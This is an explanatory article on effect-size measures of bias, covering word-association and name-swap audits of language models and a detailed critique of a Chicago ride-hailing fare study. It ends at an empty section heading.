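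Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used a measure closer to a model's output. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "___ is a programmer", and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she". Because "he" is more common in general, they divided each probability by the one BERT gave when "programmer" was also blank, then took the logarithm. With this score they found significant associations on all five topics they tried, whereas the WEAT had found none in the same model.

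### Asking a chatbot to pair words

Chat models can take a test much like the IAT in writing. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about home and work. The model had to write one of the names after each word. The score is

score = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

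It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. The same number comes from subtracting the humanities' share of the boy's subjects (2/7) from their share of the girl's (5/7). So the score is a raw gap between two proportions, with no standard deviation in it. (The paper's worked example uses a slightly different rule, the share of the home words that went to Julia and of the work words that went to Ben. The two rules agree when each name gets the same number of words.)

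Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on existing benchmarks. When a question gave too little information to single anybody out, it had correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. In the pairing test, however, the eight models together showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

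The paper reports a t statistic of 76.39 for 33,600 prompts. Dividing t by the square root of the number of prompts shows that the average score is 0.42 standard deviations above zero. This effect size is modest, although t is very large. The standard deviation used to calculate it mixes differences between models, stereotypes and prompts.

Two features of the task can inflate the scores. First, the prompt makes the model choose a name for every word, so a weak preference can produce the same list as a strong one. Second, some of the racial tests use the word "black", which also has gloomy meanings unrelated to people, as in "a black mood". These tests produced the highest scores among the racial tests, while those with African names produced lower ones. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, and part of that result may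 reflect the word's other meanings rather than race.

### Do the pairings predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. In one prompt, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. They measured bias as the share of decisions that went against the disadvantaged group, with 50 per cent as neutral. Together, the models again showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, but more weakly. The reported t statistic corresponds to an average bias of 0.22 standard deviations from neutral.

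The researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt to see whether its pairings predict its decisions. Each additional point on the pairing score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If a response scoring 0 had an even chance of a biased decision, one with the maximum score of 1 would have a 73 per cent chance. Effect sizes calculated from two OpenAI embedding models predicted GPT-4's decisions less well.

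This is more direct evidence about behaviour than most WEAT studies offer, but the design makes a link between pairings and decisions more likely. GPT-4's list of pairings was already in the conversation when it made the decision, and language models tend to continue a pattern. The decisions also closely resembled the pairings, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, GPT-4 showed less bias. The answer was yes in 91 per cent of cases when the question was whether a female student should study science, and in all cases when it was whether she should study humanities. Using a model to rank two job candidates is closer to the first design, while using it to screen applicants one at a time is closer to the second.

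### When the model reasons first

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the pairing test with and without this step on models from four companies. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and tested each one 50 times. The last column gives Cohen's d, calculated from their t statistics.

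| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning | d of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so other differences between them could explain part of the drop.

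Apsel and Jones then tried words with no link to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, such as damage, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Without reasoning, the models paired such words with negative and positive terms as expected, and reasoning did not significantly change this. So reasoning does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, as Apsel and Jones also suggest, it brings in rules about social groups that the developers had trained into the model. They caution that a lower score might reflect better answers on this task while bias persists elsewhere.

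### Counting the tokens

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) returns to the IAT's original idea of measuring effort. Instead of response time, it uses the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that a model produces while reasoning. The prompt lists the words for each category and gives a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model then categorizes one name, such as Steve. The other condition reverses the rule. In the paper's illustration, a model uses 64 tokens on Steve under the first rule and 192 under the second.

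Lee and Lai ran ten tests based on those in the original WEAT paper, with 20 phrasings of the prompt, on five models. Four of them (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens on the reversed pairings in most tests, with effect sizes that Lee and Lai describe as large. For o3-mini, every reported count was a multiple of 64, apparently because the system rounds up. Counts of 24 and 63 would both appear as 64, but a count of 65 would appear as 128. This rounding can change both the gap and the standard deviation, though Lee and Lai argue that it matters little here because it affects both conditions equally and the effects are large.

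More tokens don't necessarily mean a stronger association. The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the reverse pattern in tests on race and gender. If the counts measured only association, this result would mean that Claude links women with careers and men with family. Lee and Lai instead attribute the reversal to safety mechanisms that flagged or rejected sensitive pairings. This is plausible, but it means that the counts also reflect caution. The other four models may similarly have used extra tokens to check an instruction that looked odd. Even so, the instruction would look odd only to a model that had learned the usual pairing, so the counts are decent evidence of an association, though they measure its strength poorly. The extra reasoning is often available to read, unlike the thoughts behind a person's hesitation, and sorting it by content could show how much of it is about stereotypes,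 safety rules or the wording of the task.

The token test also provides little evidence about unfair treatment. The rule in the prompt determines the correct answer, so a model can take three times as long to categorize Steve and still do it correctly.

### Changing only the name

In a third design, the model's answer is a number. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer that person for a used car. They also asked for a starting salary, the chance of winning an election or a chess match, or an athlete's position in a draft. They ran every combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, which produced 168,000 responses.

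When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle or car, GPT-4 suggested offering much less to sellers with names common among Black Americans than to sellers with names common among White Americans. It also suggested lower offers for sellers with women's names than for those with men's. Across the scenarios, names associated with Black women had the worst outcomes. The one consistent exception was basketball, where the results favoured Black athletes. The other models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave broadly similar results.

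Adding a description had mixed effects. For a house, it created a racial gap, and some GPT-4 responses included the explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number removed the gap in most scenarios. For example, when the prompt gave a list value of $15,000 for a 2015 Honda Accord, the suggested offers were nearly the same for every group.

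This design is useful because it identifies a cause. In records of real sales, Black and White sellers may differ in the cars they own, where they live and how soon they need the money. Here the researchers change only the name in the prompt, so any difference between the averages that is too large to be chance must come from the name.

A name is only a proxy for race, however. Salinas and colleagues gave all the Black-associated first names the surname Washington and all the White-associated ones the surname Becker. Using many first names averages out the peculiarities of each one, but the peculiarities of the two surnames remain. They present their results as possible evidence of disparate impact, not as direct evidence that the models respond to race itself. Disparate impact is a legal term for when a practice that looks neutral burdens a protected group more than others.

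Later audits suggest that measured bias depends heavily on which cue is used to signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six families of models, describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. The audit also cites a study of more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries in which White women's names did best, whereas White men's names did best in Salinas and colleagues' study. An effect size for "racial bias in GPT-4" would therefore be misleading unless it were reported with the names and the task used.

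### How the sampling temperature changes d

A chat model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Researchers can repeat the prompt and calculate the standard deviation of the answers. But the user or developer can often control that spread through a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

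Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 suggests $9,000, $10,000 or $11,000 for a car when the seller has a White-associated name, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. With a Black-associated name, each price is $500 lower and the probabilities are the same. If each price counts as a single token, lowering the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature | Raw gap | Standard deviation within each group | Cohen's d | Effect size with the overall divisor |
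|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $707 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $577 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | $500 | $333 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 0 | $500 | $0 | undefined | 2.00 |

In every row, sellers with Black-associated names get offers that average $500 less than those for sellers with White-associated names, yet the effect size, d, goes from medium to as large as the formula allows. The change in d is still somewhat informative, because at a temperature of 1 randomness often gives an individual seller with a Black-associated name a higher offer than one with a White-associated name, which never happens at a temperature of zero.

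The raw gap stays the same in this example because the probabilities are symmetrical, but it can change too. Suppose the model picks $10,000 over $9,000 55 per cent of the time for one group and 45 per cent for the other. The average gap is $100. At a temperature of zero, the first group always gets $10,000 and the second always gets $9,000, so the gap grows to $1,000. If the figures were 65 and 55 per cent, the average gap would also be $100, but it would disappear at a temperature of zero because both groups would always get the higher price. An audit therefore has to run the model at the temperature people will use.

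Salinas and colleagues used default settings, as did Bai and colleagues for the commercial models in their main tests. Default settings are sensible for describing ordinary use, but developers choose their own, so a higher d in one company's model may only mean that its answers vary less.

### Which spread goes underneath?

Even at a fixed temperature, d depends on which answers researchers include in the standard deviation. In the example at a temperature of 1, the $500 gap gives a d of 0.71 for repeated answers about one car. If the researchers pooled answers about many cars, whose average prices had a standard deviation of $5,000, the same gap would give a d of about 0.10. Salinas and colleagues standardised the responses to compare names across scenarios measured in dollars and probabilities, but a standardised difference no longer shows how much money a seller would lose.

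Repeating each prompt more often is an easy way to get a smaller p-value, but the result applies only to the names and prompts tested. To learn about other names or wordings, researchers have to test more of each.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of Bai and colleagues' paper, Jessica Hullman (2024) points out that the effect size depends on whether the spread is measured across prompts, training runs or models. There is no agreed standard, so a large effect size is not hard to find. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to use a model for, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model's bias with that of other ways of doing the same task, including having people do it.

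## How was Cohen's d applied to ride-hailing fares in Chicago?

In June 2020, Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan posted the first version of *Iterative Effect-Size Bias in Ridehailing*, a study of fares set by the software of Uber, Lyft and Via, whose apps let people book a car. They published a revised version in 2021. They worked from records of completed trips, so they could not change one detail and keep everything else the same, as researchers did with names in the chatbot prompts. The records contain nothing about the riders, so Pandey and Caliskan compared neighbourhoods instead of people.

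Pandey and Caliskan cite the 1998 IAT paper and the WEAT paper, of which Caliskan was the lead author, as precedents for measuring bias with an effect size. They calculate it much as the WEAT does, by subtracting one group's average from another's and dividing by the overall standard deviation. A fare is something a person actually pays, whereas response times and cosines are only signs of an association, so researchers had to find out separately whether people with high IAT scores, or software built on the word vectors, treat anybody worse.

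The two researchers define AI bias as a difference in outcomes between groups. By this definition, a pricing system is biased if fares differ between neighbourhoods with different demographics, whatever the reason and whether or not the software has information about race. The researchers said in a statement quoted in Block Club Chicago's *Uber, Lyft Charges More for Riders Going to Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods* (2020) that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality" but do measure an unintended disparate impact.

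### From trips to neighbourhood averages

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report every trip. The City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* dataset lists each trip's fare to the nearest $2.50, its time to the nearest 15 minutes, and in most cases the census tracts where it began and ended. Pandey and Caliskan started with 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. The first version of their paper gives December 2019 as the end date, but Schneider (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Uber and Lyft Surge Pricing in Chicago*, counted 129 million trips by then, so September fits better. According to VentureBeat, about 68 million trips remained after they dropped shared rides and incomplete records.

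The rounding hides some price differences completely. In Schneider's example, high demand raises a $4 fare to $6, but both appear in the data as $5. The error can reach $1.25, which changes the price per mile by $1.25 on a one-mile trip but by only 12.5 cents on a ten-mile trip. Most of these errors should cancel out over thousands of trips, though less reliably where many trips cost nearly the same small amount.

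The missing locations are a bigger concern. Schneider found that the data include the tract for only about 75 per cent of trips. To protect privacy, the city withholds it when two or fewer trips connect the same pair of tracts within 15 minutes. This happens most where people seldom use ride-hailing, including much of the south and west of the city, where incomes tend to be lower. Trips without a tract cannot count towards any tract's average, so the averages for these neighbourhoods come disproportionately from their busier routes and hours.

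Pandey and Caliskan calculated the average fare per mile of the remaining trips for each of 1,159 census tracts. A four-mile trip costing $10, for example, counts as $2.50 per mile. They calculated separate averages for the tracts where trips began and the tracts where they ended. Chicago has only 866 tracts, so the data must include some suburbs.

They then joined these averages to the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau estimates the make-up of each tract's population. They used six percentages from the survey. Five were the shares of residents who are not white, are older than 40, have at most a high school education, live below the poverty line, and are not US citizens. The sixth was the share of homes worth less than the city's median price. They also counted pickups and dropoffs per square metre as a rough measure of demand.

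### Splitting the city at every threshold

An effect size of this kind needs two groups, but the share of non-white residents can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent. An analyst could call tracts above 50 per cent "non-white" and the rest "white", but the answer might be different with a cut-off of 40. Pandey and Caliskan therefore repeat the comparison at thresholds across the whole range of the data. For an attribute X, a fare per mile Y and a threshold t, they calculate

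d(X, Y, t) = (mean of Y in tracts with X below t − mean of Y in tracts with X above t) / standard deviation of Y over all tracts

(A sentence in the appendix describes a threshold of 30 as comparing tracts that have 30 per cent of residents below the poverty line with tracts that have 70 per cent above it. Those are the same tracts. The formula compares tracts below 30 per cent with tracts above it.)

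The paper calls the result Cohen's d, but the divisor is the overall standard deviation, taken across tract averages and not individual fares.

Suppose a city has five tracts, with non-white shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent and average fares of $2.00, $2.60, $2.80, $2.60 and $2.50 per mile. The overall standard deviation is $0.27. There are four ways to split the tracts in order:

| Threshold | Mean fare below | Mean fare above | Gap | Effect size |
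|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.00 | $2.63 | −$0.63 | −2.33 |
| 40% | $2.30 | $2.63 | −$0.33 | −1.24 |
| 60% | $2.47 | $2.55 | −$0.08 | −0.31 |
| 80% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.00 | 0.00 |

The last step averages the column of effect sizes into one number, the combined effect size. Pandey and Caliskan use the same random-effects average as the CEAT, with thresholds in place of samples of sentences. Each effect size's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its own variance and the variance between thresholds. If the weights were equal, the toy city's combined effect size would be −0.97.

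In standard meta-analysis, an effect size is more uncertain when one group is small. If a threshold puts 58 of the 1,159 tracts on one side, the variance of the effect size is about five times as large as for an even split. If the weights depended only on this variance, the even split would get about five times the weight. Adding the same between-threshold variance to both makes the weights more equal. If that added variance were 0.05, for example, the even split would get only 1.3 times the weight. The combined effect size is then close to a plain average over thresholds, so a part of the range with few tracts can count nearly as much as one with hundreds.

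### One city is not a collection of studies

Statisticians developed the random-effects model to pool separate studies, each with its own participants, but here every effect size comes from the same 1,159 tracts. If the tracts were spread evenly over the range, changing the threshold by one percentage point would move only about a dozen of them from one group to the other, so neighbouring effect sizes would be nearly identical.

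In the toy city, the $2.00 tract is in the lower group in all four splits. Removing it leaves three splits and changes the average effect size from −0.97 to +0.87. The four negative or zero results depended on this one low-fare tract, so they did not independently confirm one another. Among 1,159 tracts, no single one has that much influence, but a cluster of unusual tracts could still affect the results at many thresholds.

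*Dealing with effect size multiplicity in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* warns against treating effect sizes as independent when the same participants contribute to several of them. *The impacts of hydropower on freshwater macroinvertebrate richness* faced a similar problem because many of its measurements came from the same study or from nearby places. It rejected the ordinary random-effects model and added robust variance estimation, a correction that allows for such overlaps. However, that correction relies on having many independent studies, and the Chicago fares come from a single city.

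The combined effect size is still a usable description despite the overlap, because overlapping comparisons can be averaged. But the overlap invalidates the model's usual margin of error, which is calculated as if each threshold provided independent evidence. Pandey and Caliskan instead used a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. If each shuffle reassigns the fares among the tracts and repeats the entire calculation, the shuffled splits overlap as much as the real ones, so the test does not require the splits to be independent.

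Shuffling also treats the tracts as interchangeable, but adjacent tracts tend to have similar fares and residents, and Chicago, as the researcher Os Keyes told New Scientist, "remains highly geographically segregated". When the tracts within a large area resemble one another, a chance difference between two areas can look like a pattern across hundreds of tracts. Random shuffling breaks up these areas, so it produces large gaps less often than chance would in a real city. The study's p-values are therefore probably too small, but it is hard to tell by how much without a test that keeps neighbouring tracts together.

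### Reading the sign

The formula subtracts the average fare in tracts with more of a given characteristic from the average fare in tracts with less of it. A result of −0.32 for non-white residents therefore means that fares are lower in tracts with a smaller non-white share. A positive result means that fares fall as the share rises.

The education and house-price results are especially easy to misread because both percentages count the lower end of the scale. A positive result for "high school education or less" means that fares are higher where more residents went to college, and one for "homes below the median price" means that fares are higher where houses cost more.

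*Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020), in New Scientist, reported the reverse, that fares were higher where house prices and education levels were lower. VentureBeat got both directions right. Even the paper's appendix describes the result for age as negative, although the table gives it as 0.66. The paper's first version had a second symbol beside each score to show whether fares rose or fell, so "−0.31/+" meant a negative score and rising fares. The final table omits this symbol.

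### The results

| Attribute of the tract | Pickup | p | Dropoff | p | Fares are higher where there are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.32 | < 0.001 | more non-white residents |
| Older than 40 | 0.66 | < 0.001 | 0.69 | < 0.001 | fewer people over 40 |
| High school education or less | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.17 | more people with college education |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | 0.05 | −0.28 | < 0.001 | more poor residents |
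| Not US citizens | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.54 | (no significant difference) |
| Homes below the median price | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 | fewer cheap homes |
| Pickups per square metre | −1.57 | < 0.001 | −1.59 | < 0.001 | more pickups |
| Dropoffs per square metre | −1.57 | < 0.001 | −1.57 | < 0.001 | more dropoffs |

The number of trips has by far the strongest association with fares. Among residents' characteristics, age has the strongest association, with an effect size between medium and large on Cohen's scale. The effect sizes for race and poverty are between small and medium for dropoffs and near small for pickups. Each attribute's association with fares has the same direction for pickups and dropoffs.

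The abstract reports four combined effect sizes: −0.32 for non-white residents, −0.28 for poverty, 0.69 for age and 0.24 for education. Each is the larger of the pickup and dropoff figures, which is the dropoff figure for all but education. The choice matters for education because the dropoff figure of 0.15 is not significant.

The effect size for house prices fell by about two-thirds between versions. In June 2020 it was 0.68 for pickups and 0.70 for dropoffs, and the abstract listed it as the second-largest effect. In the final table, which starts from the same 100.7 million trips, it is 0.23 and 0.19. The other demographic results changed much less. The drop suggests that a combined effect size can depend heavily on how the analyst prepares the data and chooses the thresholds.

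Pandey and Caliskan calculated each row of the table separately. The same tracts may have many young residents, many college graduates and few cheap homes, so these rows may partly describe the same price difference. For instance, the method does not estimate how much of the price gap by race would remain between tracts with the same age profile.

### What the combined figure hides

The paper also plots the effect size at every threshold. One of its curves for non-white residents runs from about −1.10 at a threshold of 5 per cent to about −0.15 at 60 per cent. So fares in almost entirely white tracts are more than a standard deviation lower than in the rest of the city, but the gap is small when the city is split at 60 per cent non-white. The curve fits better with a group of unusually cheap, nearly all-white tracts and much smaller differences elsewhere, as in the toy city, than with fares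 rising steadily with the non-white share, as −0.32 alone might suggest.

How much weight to give the −1.10 depends on how many tracts have less than 5 per cent non-white residents. If only a few do, their average could reflect something particular to those places, such as long trips to the edge of the city.

The curve for poverty changes sign at a threshold of about 15 per cent. Below that, the effect size is positive because the tracts with the least poverty have higher fares than the rest, and above it the effect size is negative because the tracts with the most poverty do. Fares therefore seem to be highest in the tracts with the least and the most poverty, and lower in between. The curve for education follows the same pattern but changes sign at about 70 per cent. This pattern helps to explain how fares can be higher both in poorer areas and in better-educated ones.

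Pandey and Caliskan present the use of many thresholds as an advantage over a correlation, because it does not assume that fares rise or fall in a straight line. The curves do have this advantage, but averaging a curve that is positive on the left and negative on the right discards what the extra thresholds added. The combined figure of −0.19 for poverty at pickup does not show the bend any more than a correlation would. The curves for house prices and citizenship are nearly flat, so their combined figures are fair summaries.

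### The gap in dollars

The appendix also plots the average fares on either side of each threshold. Fares averaged about $3.00 per mile in tracts where fewer than 20 per cent of residents are over 40, and about $2.50 in tracts where more than 20 per cent are. The raw gap of 50 cents per mile comes to $2.50 on a five-mile ride. Tracts with so few residents over 40 are unusually young, so this is not the typical difference between younger and older areas.

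These charts show how much more people paid, which the combined effect size does not. Readers can also use them to judge the gap relative to the fare, which is 20 per cent higher in the younger tracts.

The City of Chicago still publishes the trip data, including trips from 2025 onwards, so others can repeat the calculation with newer fares. *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, updated in August 2026, uses the same source but reports differences in dollars. For each month, it fits a base charge, a rate per mile and a rate per minute to the fares, then plots how far the average trip from each part of the city is above or below the fitted fare. The charts contain no information about residents, so they cannot replace the comparison by race or age, but the same approach could express that comparison in dollars per trip.

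### Errors in the census survey

The census percentages are estimates from a sample of residents, and the Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with each one. Pandey and Caliskan repeated their calculations twice to allow for this, once after subtracting the margin from every tract's percentage and once after adding it. The table shows the results, with p-values in brackets.

| Attribute | Pickup, margin subtracted | Pickup, margin added | Dropoff, margin subtracted | Dropoff, margin added |
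|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | −0.13 (0.20) | −0.23 (0.02) | −0.29 (< 0.001) | −0.35 (< 0.001) |
| Older than 40 | 0.64 (< 0.001) | 0.67 (< 0.001) | 0.66 (< 0.001) | 0.70 (< 0.001) |
| High school education or less | 0.34 (< 0.001) | 0.30 (< 0.001) | 0.25 (< 0.001) | 0.19 (0.06) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.11 (0.31) | −0.08 (0.45) | −0.18 (0.07) | −0.21 (0.04) |
| Not US citizens | −0.07 (0.51) | 0.01 (0.93) | −0.01 (0.93) | 0.03 (0.79) |
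| Homes below the median price | 0.24 (0.01) | 0.27 (0.02) | 0.28 (< 0.001) | 0.19 (0.06) |

The age results hardly change, and the dropoff result for non-white residents remains significant. The pickup result for non-white residents loses significance when the researchers subtract the margins. Poverty is the least secure of the abstract's four findings because its pickup result loses significance in both calculations and its dropoff result does so in one. The dropoff result for education, by contrast, becomes significant when they subtract the margins.

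This check is limited because it moves every tract's percentage in the same direction, while real survey errors would raise some and lower others. If every tract had the same margin, adding it would leave the tracts in the same order and every possible split unchanged. The results change only because some tracts have wider margins than others, which changes their order. This is why the poverty result at pickup can shrink both when the percentages go down and when they go up. A more realistic check would draw a random error for each tract, recalculate the combined effect size, and repeat this many times.

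### Neighbourhoods and riders

Even perfect census figures would describe a tract's residents rather than its ride-hailing passengers. In the first version of the study, Pandey and Caliskan tested how well neighbourhood data can stand in for personal data. They used a Chicago police list of 224,235 people, each with a score for their risk of involvement in gun violence. From the race recorded for each person, they calculated a Cohen's d of 2.61 for the racial gap in scores. When they instead used census data for the tract of arrest, the combined effect size was only 0.40.

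They concluded that their method detects a real disparity but understates it, and that the fare gap between individual riders might likewise be larger than the gap between neighbourhoods. But the police scores are a poor guide to fares, because they belong to individuals and can vary with race within a tract. If a fare depends only on the place, time and route, the gap between riders will be smaller than the gap between neighbourhoods. Suppose that one tract is 80 per cent white with fares of $2.50 per mile, another is 20 per cent white with fares of $3.00, and equal numbers of people ride from each, matching the racial makeup of its residents. White riders then pay $2.60 per mile on average and non-white riders $2.90, a gap of 30 cents, compared with 50 cents between the tracts.

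## What does the Chicago result show about the pricing algorithm?

*Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, the final version of Pandey and Caliskan's study, concludes that the pricing algorithms learn bias from how people in different neighbourhoods use the apps. But the trip records show what riders paid, not how the software calculated the fare. A fixed tariff with a starting charge, a rate per mile and a rate per minute would also produce different fares per mile in different neighbourhoods if trips there differed in speed or length.

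### Slower trips

The apps charge for time as well as distance, so a slow mile costs more than a fast one. Pandey and Caliskan repeated their calculation using seconds per mile instead of fares, and again using taxi fares from the same eleven months. The table gives the combined effect sizes for dropoffs, with p-values in brackets. A negative number means that the fare or time per mile is higher where more residents belong to the listed group.

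| Attribute of the dropoff tract | Ride-hailing fare per mile | Ride-hailing seconds per mile | Taxi fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | −0.32 (< 0.001) | −0.31 (< 0.001) | 0.07 (0.50) |
| Older than 40 | 0.69 (< 0.001) | 0.70 (< 0.001) | 0.52 (< 0.001) |
| High school education or less | 0.15 (0.17) | 0.08 (0.43) | 0.41 (< 0.001) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.28 (< 0.001) | −0.25 (< 0.001) | 0.05 (0.59) |
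| Not US citizens | −0.07 (0.54) | −0.11 (0.32) | 0.04 (0.71) |
| Homes below the median price | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.08) | 0.32 (< 0.001) |

The first two columns never differ by more than 0.07. For pickups, the largest difference is 0.11. Trips to poorer and less white areas were therefore both slower and more expensive, by about the same number of standard deviations. The authors accept that trip duration may explain the higher fares there.

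However, matching effect sizes don't show that time accounts for the whole gap. Suppose the standard deviation between tracts is 50 cents for fares per mile and 60 seconds for time per mile. An effect size of 0.32 would be 16 cents, and one of 0.31 would be about 19 seconds. If the app charges 30 cents a minute, those 19 seconds cost about 9 cents, a little over half the gap. At 50 cents a minute, they would account for nearly all of it. Comparing fares for trips of the same length and duration would show whether time explains the whole gap, but the study does not do this.

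Pandey and Caliskan define bias as a difference in outcomes, so they would still count a price gap caused by slow traffic as bias. They point out that residents pay for trip duration even though they can't control it. But if the per-minute charge causes the gap, it could arise without the software having learned anything about neighbourhoods, and changing how the software forecasts demand would not close it.

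### Short trips cost more per mile

Fare per mile also depends on how far people travel. The study quotes Yellow Cab Chicago's tariff as $3.25 plus $2.25 per mile. At those rates, a one-mile trip costs $5.50 per mile and a ten-mile trip costs about $2.58 per mile. A neighbourhood where people take short rides will therefore have a higher average fare per mile, even if every passenger pays by the same rule.

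Leccese (2024), in *Taxing Ride-sharing*, gives average prices both per ride and per mile, for the weeks before a city tax rise in January 2020. The economist called a part of Chicago Black or White if at least 60 per cent of its residents belonged to that group. These are the figures for weekday rides between 10 am and 10 pm:

| Destination | From Black areas | From White areas |
|---|---|---|
| The Loop (the central business district) | $16.40 ($2.28 per mile) | $13.87 ($3.17 per mile) |
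| Other employment centres | $16.09 ($3.05 per mile) | $11.88 ($4.44 per mile) |
| Elsewhere | $12.72 ($3.99 per mile) | $15.25 ($3.34 per mile) |

In every row, the area with the higher price per ride has the lower price per mile. Across all the rides in Leccese's data, including the morning ones, the average price per ride is about $14.40 from Black areas and $13.10 from White areas, but the average price per mile is about $3.50 from Black areas and $4.00 from White areas.

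Rides from White areas cost more per mile, the opposite of what Pandey and Caliskan found for pickups in tracts with more white residents. Pandey and Caliskan count every tract equally, however few rides it has, and put all non-white residents in one category. Leccese's figures include taxes and leave out nights, weekends, rides from the Loop and areas without a clear majority. Both calculations are valid, and together they show that the direction of the racial gap can depend on the unit and on how the analyst weights the rides.

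### The taxi comparison

Taxi meters have no surge pricing, so high demand cannot raise the rate. Taxi trips still cost more per mile when they ended in younger, better-educated and more expensive areas. Gaps like these can arise without a pricing algorithm, for instance because trips to such areas are shorter. The effect for education is larger for taxis (0.41) than for ride-hailing (0.15). But taxi fares show no association with age at pickup (−0.04), where the ride-hailing effect is 0.66, so the comparison with taxis leaves most of that gap unexplained.

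For race and poverty, the taxi results are close to zero. The ride-hailing and taxi results probably do differ, although one being significant and the other not does not prove it. The study's p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 for each effect size. For race at dropoff, the two results are 0.39 apart, which is nearly three standard errors of the difference if their errors are independent. This is the paper's best evidence that something about ride-hailing itself, not only the city's layout, contributes to the racial gap.

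Surge pricing may not explain the difference between the ride-hailing and taxi results. If taxi meters charge less for time than the apps do, slow traffic alone would raise ride-hailing fares more than taxi fares. People may also take taxis for different journeys, and the taxi records cover 820 tracts, compared with 1,159 for ride-hailing. The taxi records were also messy, with over 1,000 rides at more than $1,000 per mile. Pandey and Caliskan used a statistical model to filter out anomalous rides. This removed about a fifth of the complete records, some of which may have been genuine. A stricter test would compare the two services on the same routes at the same hours.

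### Too few drivers?

Surge pricing raises fares where requests outnumber the available drivers. Pandey and Caliskan think high demand and longer trip times may explain why fares are higher in younger and better-educated neighbourhoods. High demand does not explain the higher fares in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, which have fewer trips per square metre than others. Pandey and Caliskan therefore suspect that drivers are scarce there, even relative to the low demand.

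They suggest several reasons for such a shortage. Drivers may avoid some areas out of prejudice or fear of crime, and Uber let them choose a destination twice a day. Salon (2020) cites evidence of prejudice among drivers in other cities, from a 2016 study which found that drivers cancelled on 11.2 per cent of men with names that sounded African American and 4.5 per cent of white men. The companies also pay bonuses for working in particular zones, which can draw drivers away from the rest of the city. An anonymous Chicago driver told the researchers that prices surged in low-income areas after Uber introduced such bonuses elsewhere. Residents of these neighbourhoods may also have to travel to busy districts at rush hour for work or entertainment.

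The evidence from Chicago for these explanations is thin. Fares correlate with crime at pickup (0.47) and dropoff (0.49), which fits the idea that drivers avoid dangerous areas. But the crime figures are counts per tract, not rates. Busy places tend to have more crime because more people are there, and they also have higher fares.

To test the explanations, the researchers would have needed data on the requests that no driver accepted, the number of drivers nearby, and the boundaries of the surge and bonus zones. None of this is public. The records also do not identify the company, so the results combine fares set by Uber's, Lyft's and Via's algorithms. Differences between the companies may matter. In New York, where the data do name the company, *Ride-Hailing Fares and Demand Interactions* (Paithankar, Kockelman and Gurumurthy, 2025) estimates that a rise in demand of one standard deviation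 increases Uber's fares per mile by 9 per cent and Lyft's by only 2.2 per cent. It also cites Parvez and colleagues, who found that rides beginning farther from the business district cost more, all else equal, presumably because drivers had to travel farther without a passenger. Distance from the centre could therefore raise fares in outlying neighbourhoods even if no driver avoided them.

### The companies' replies

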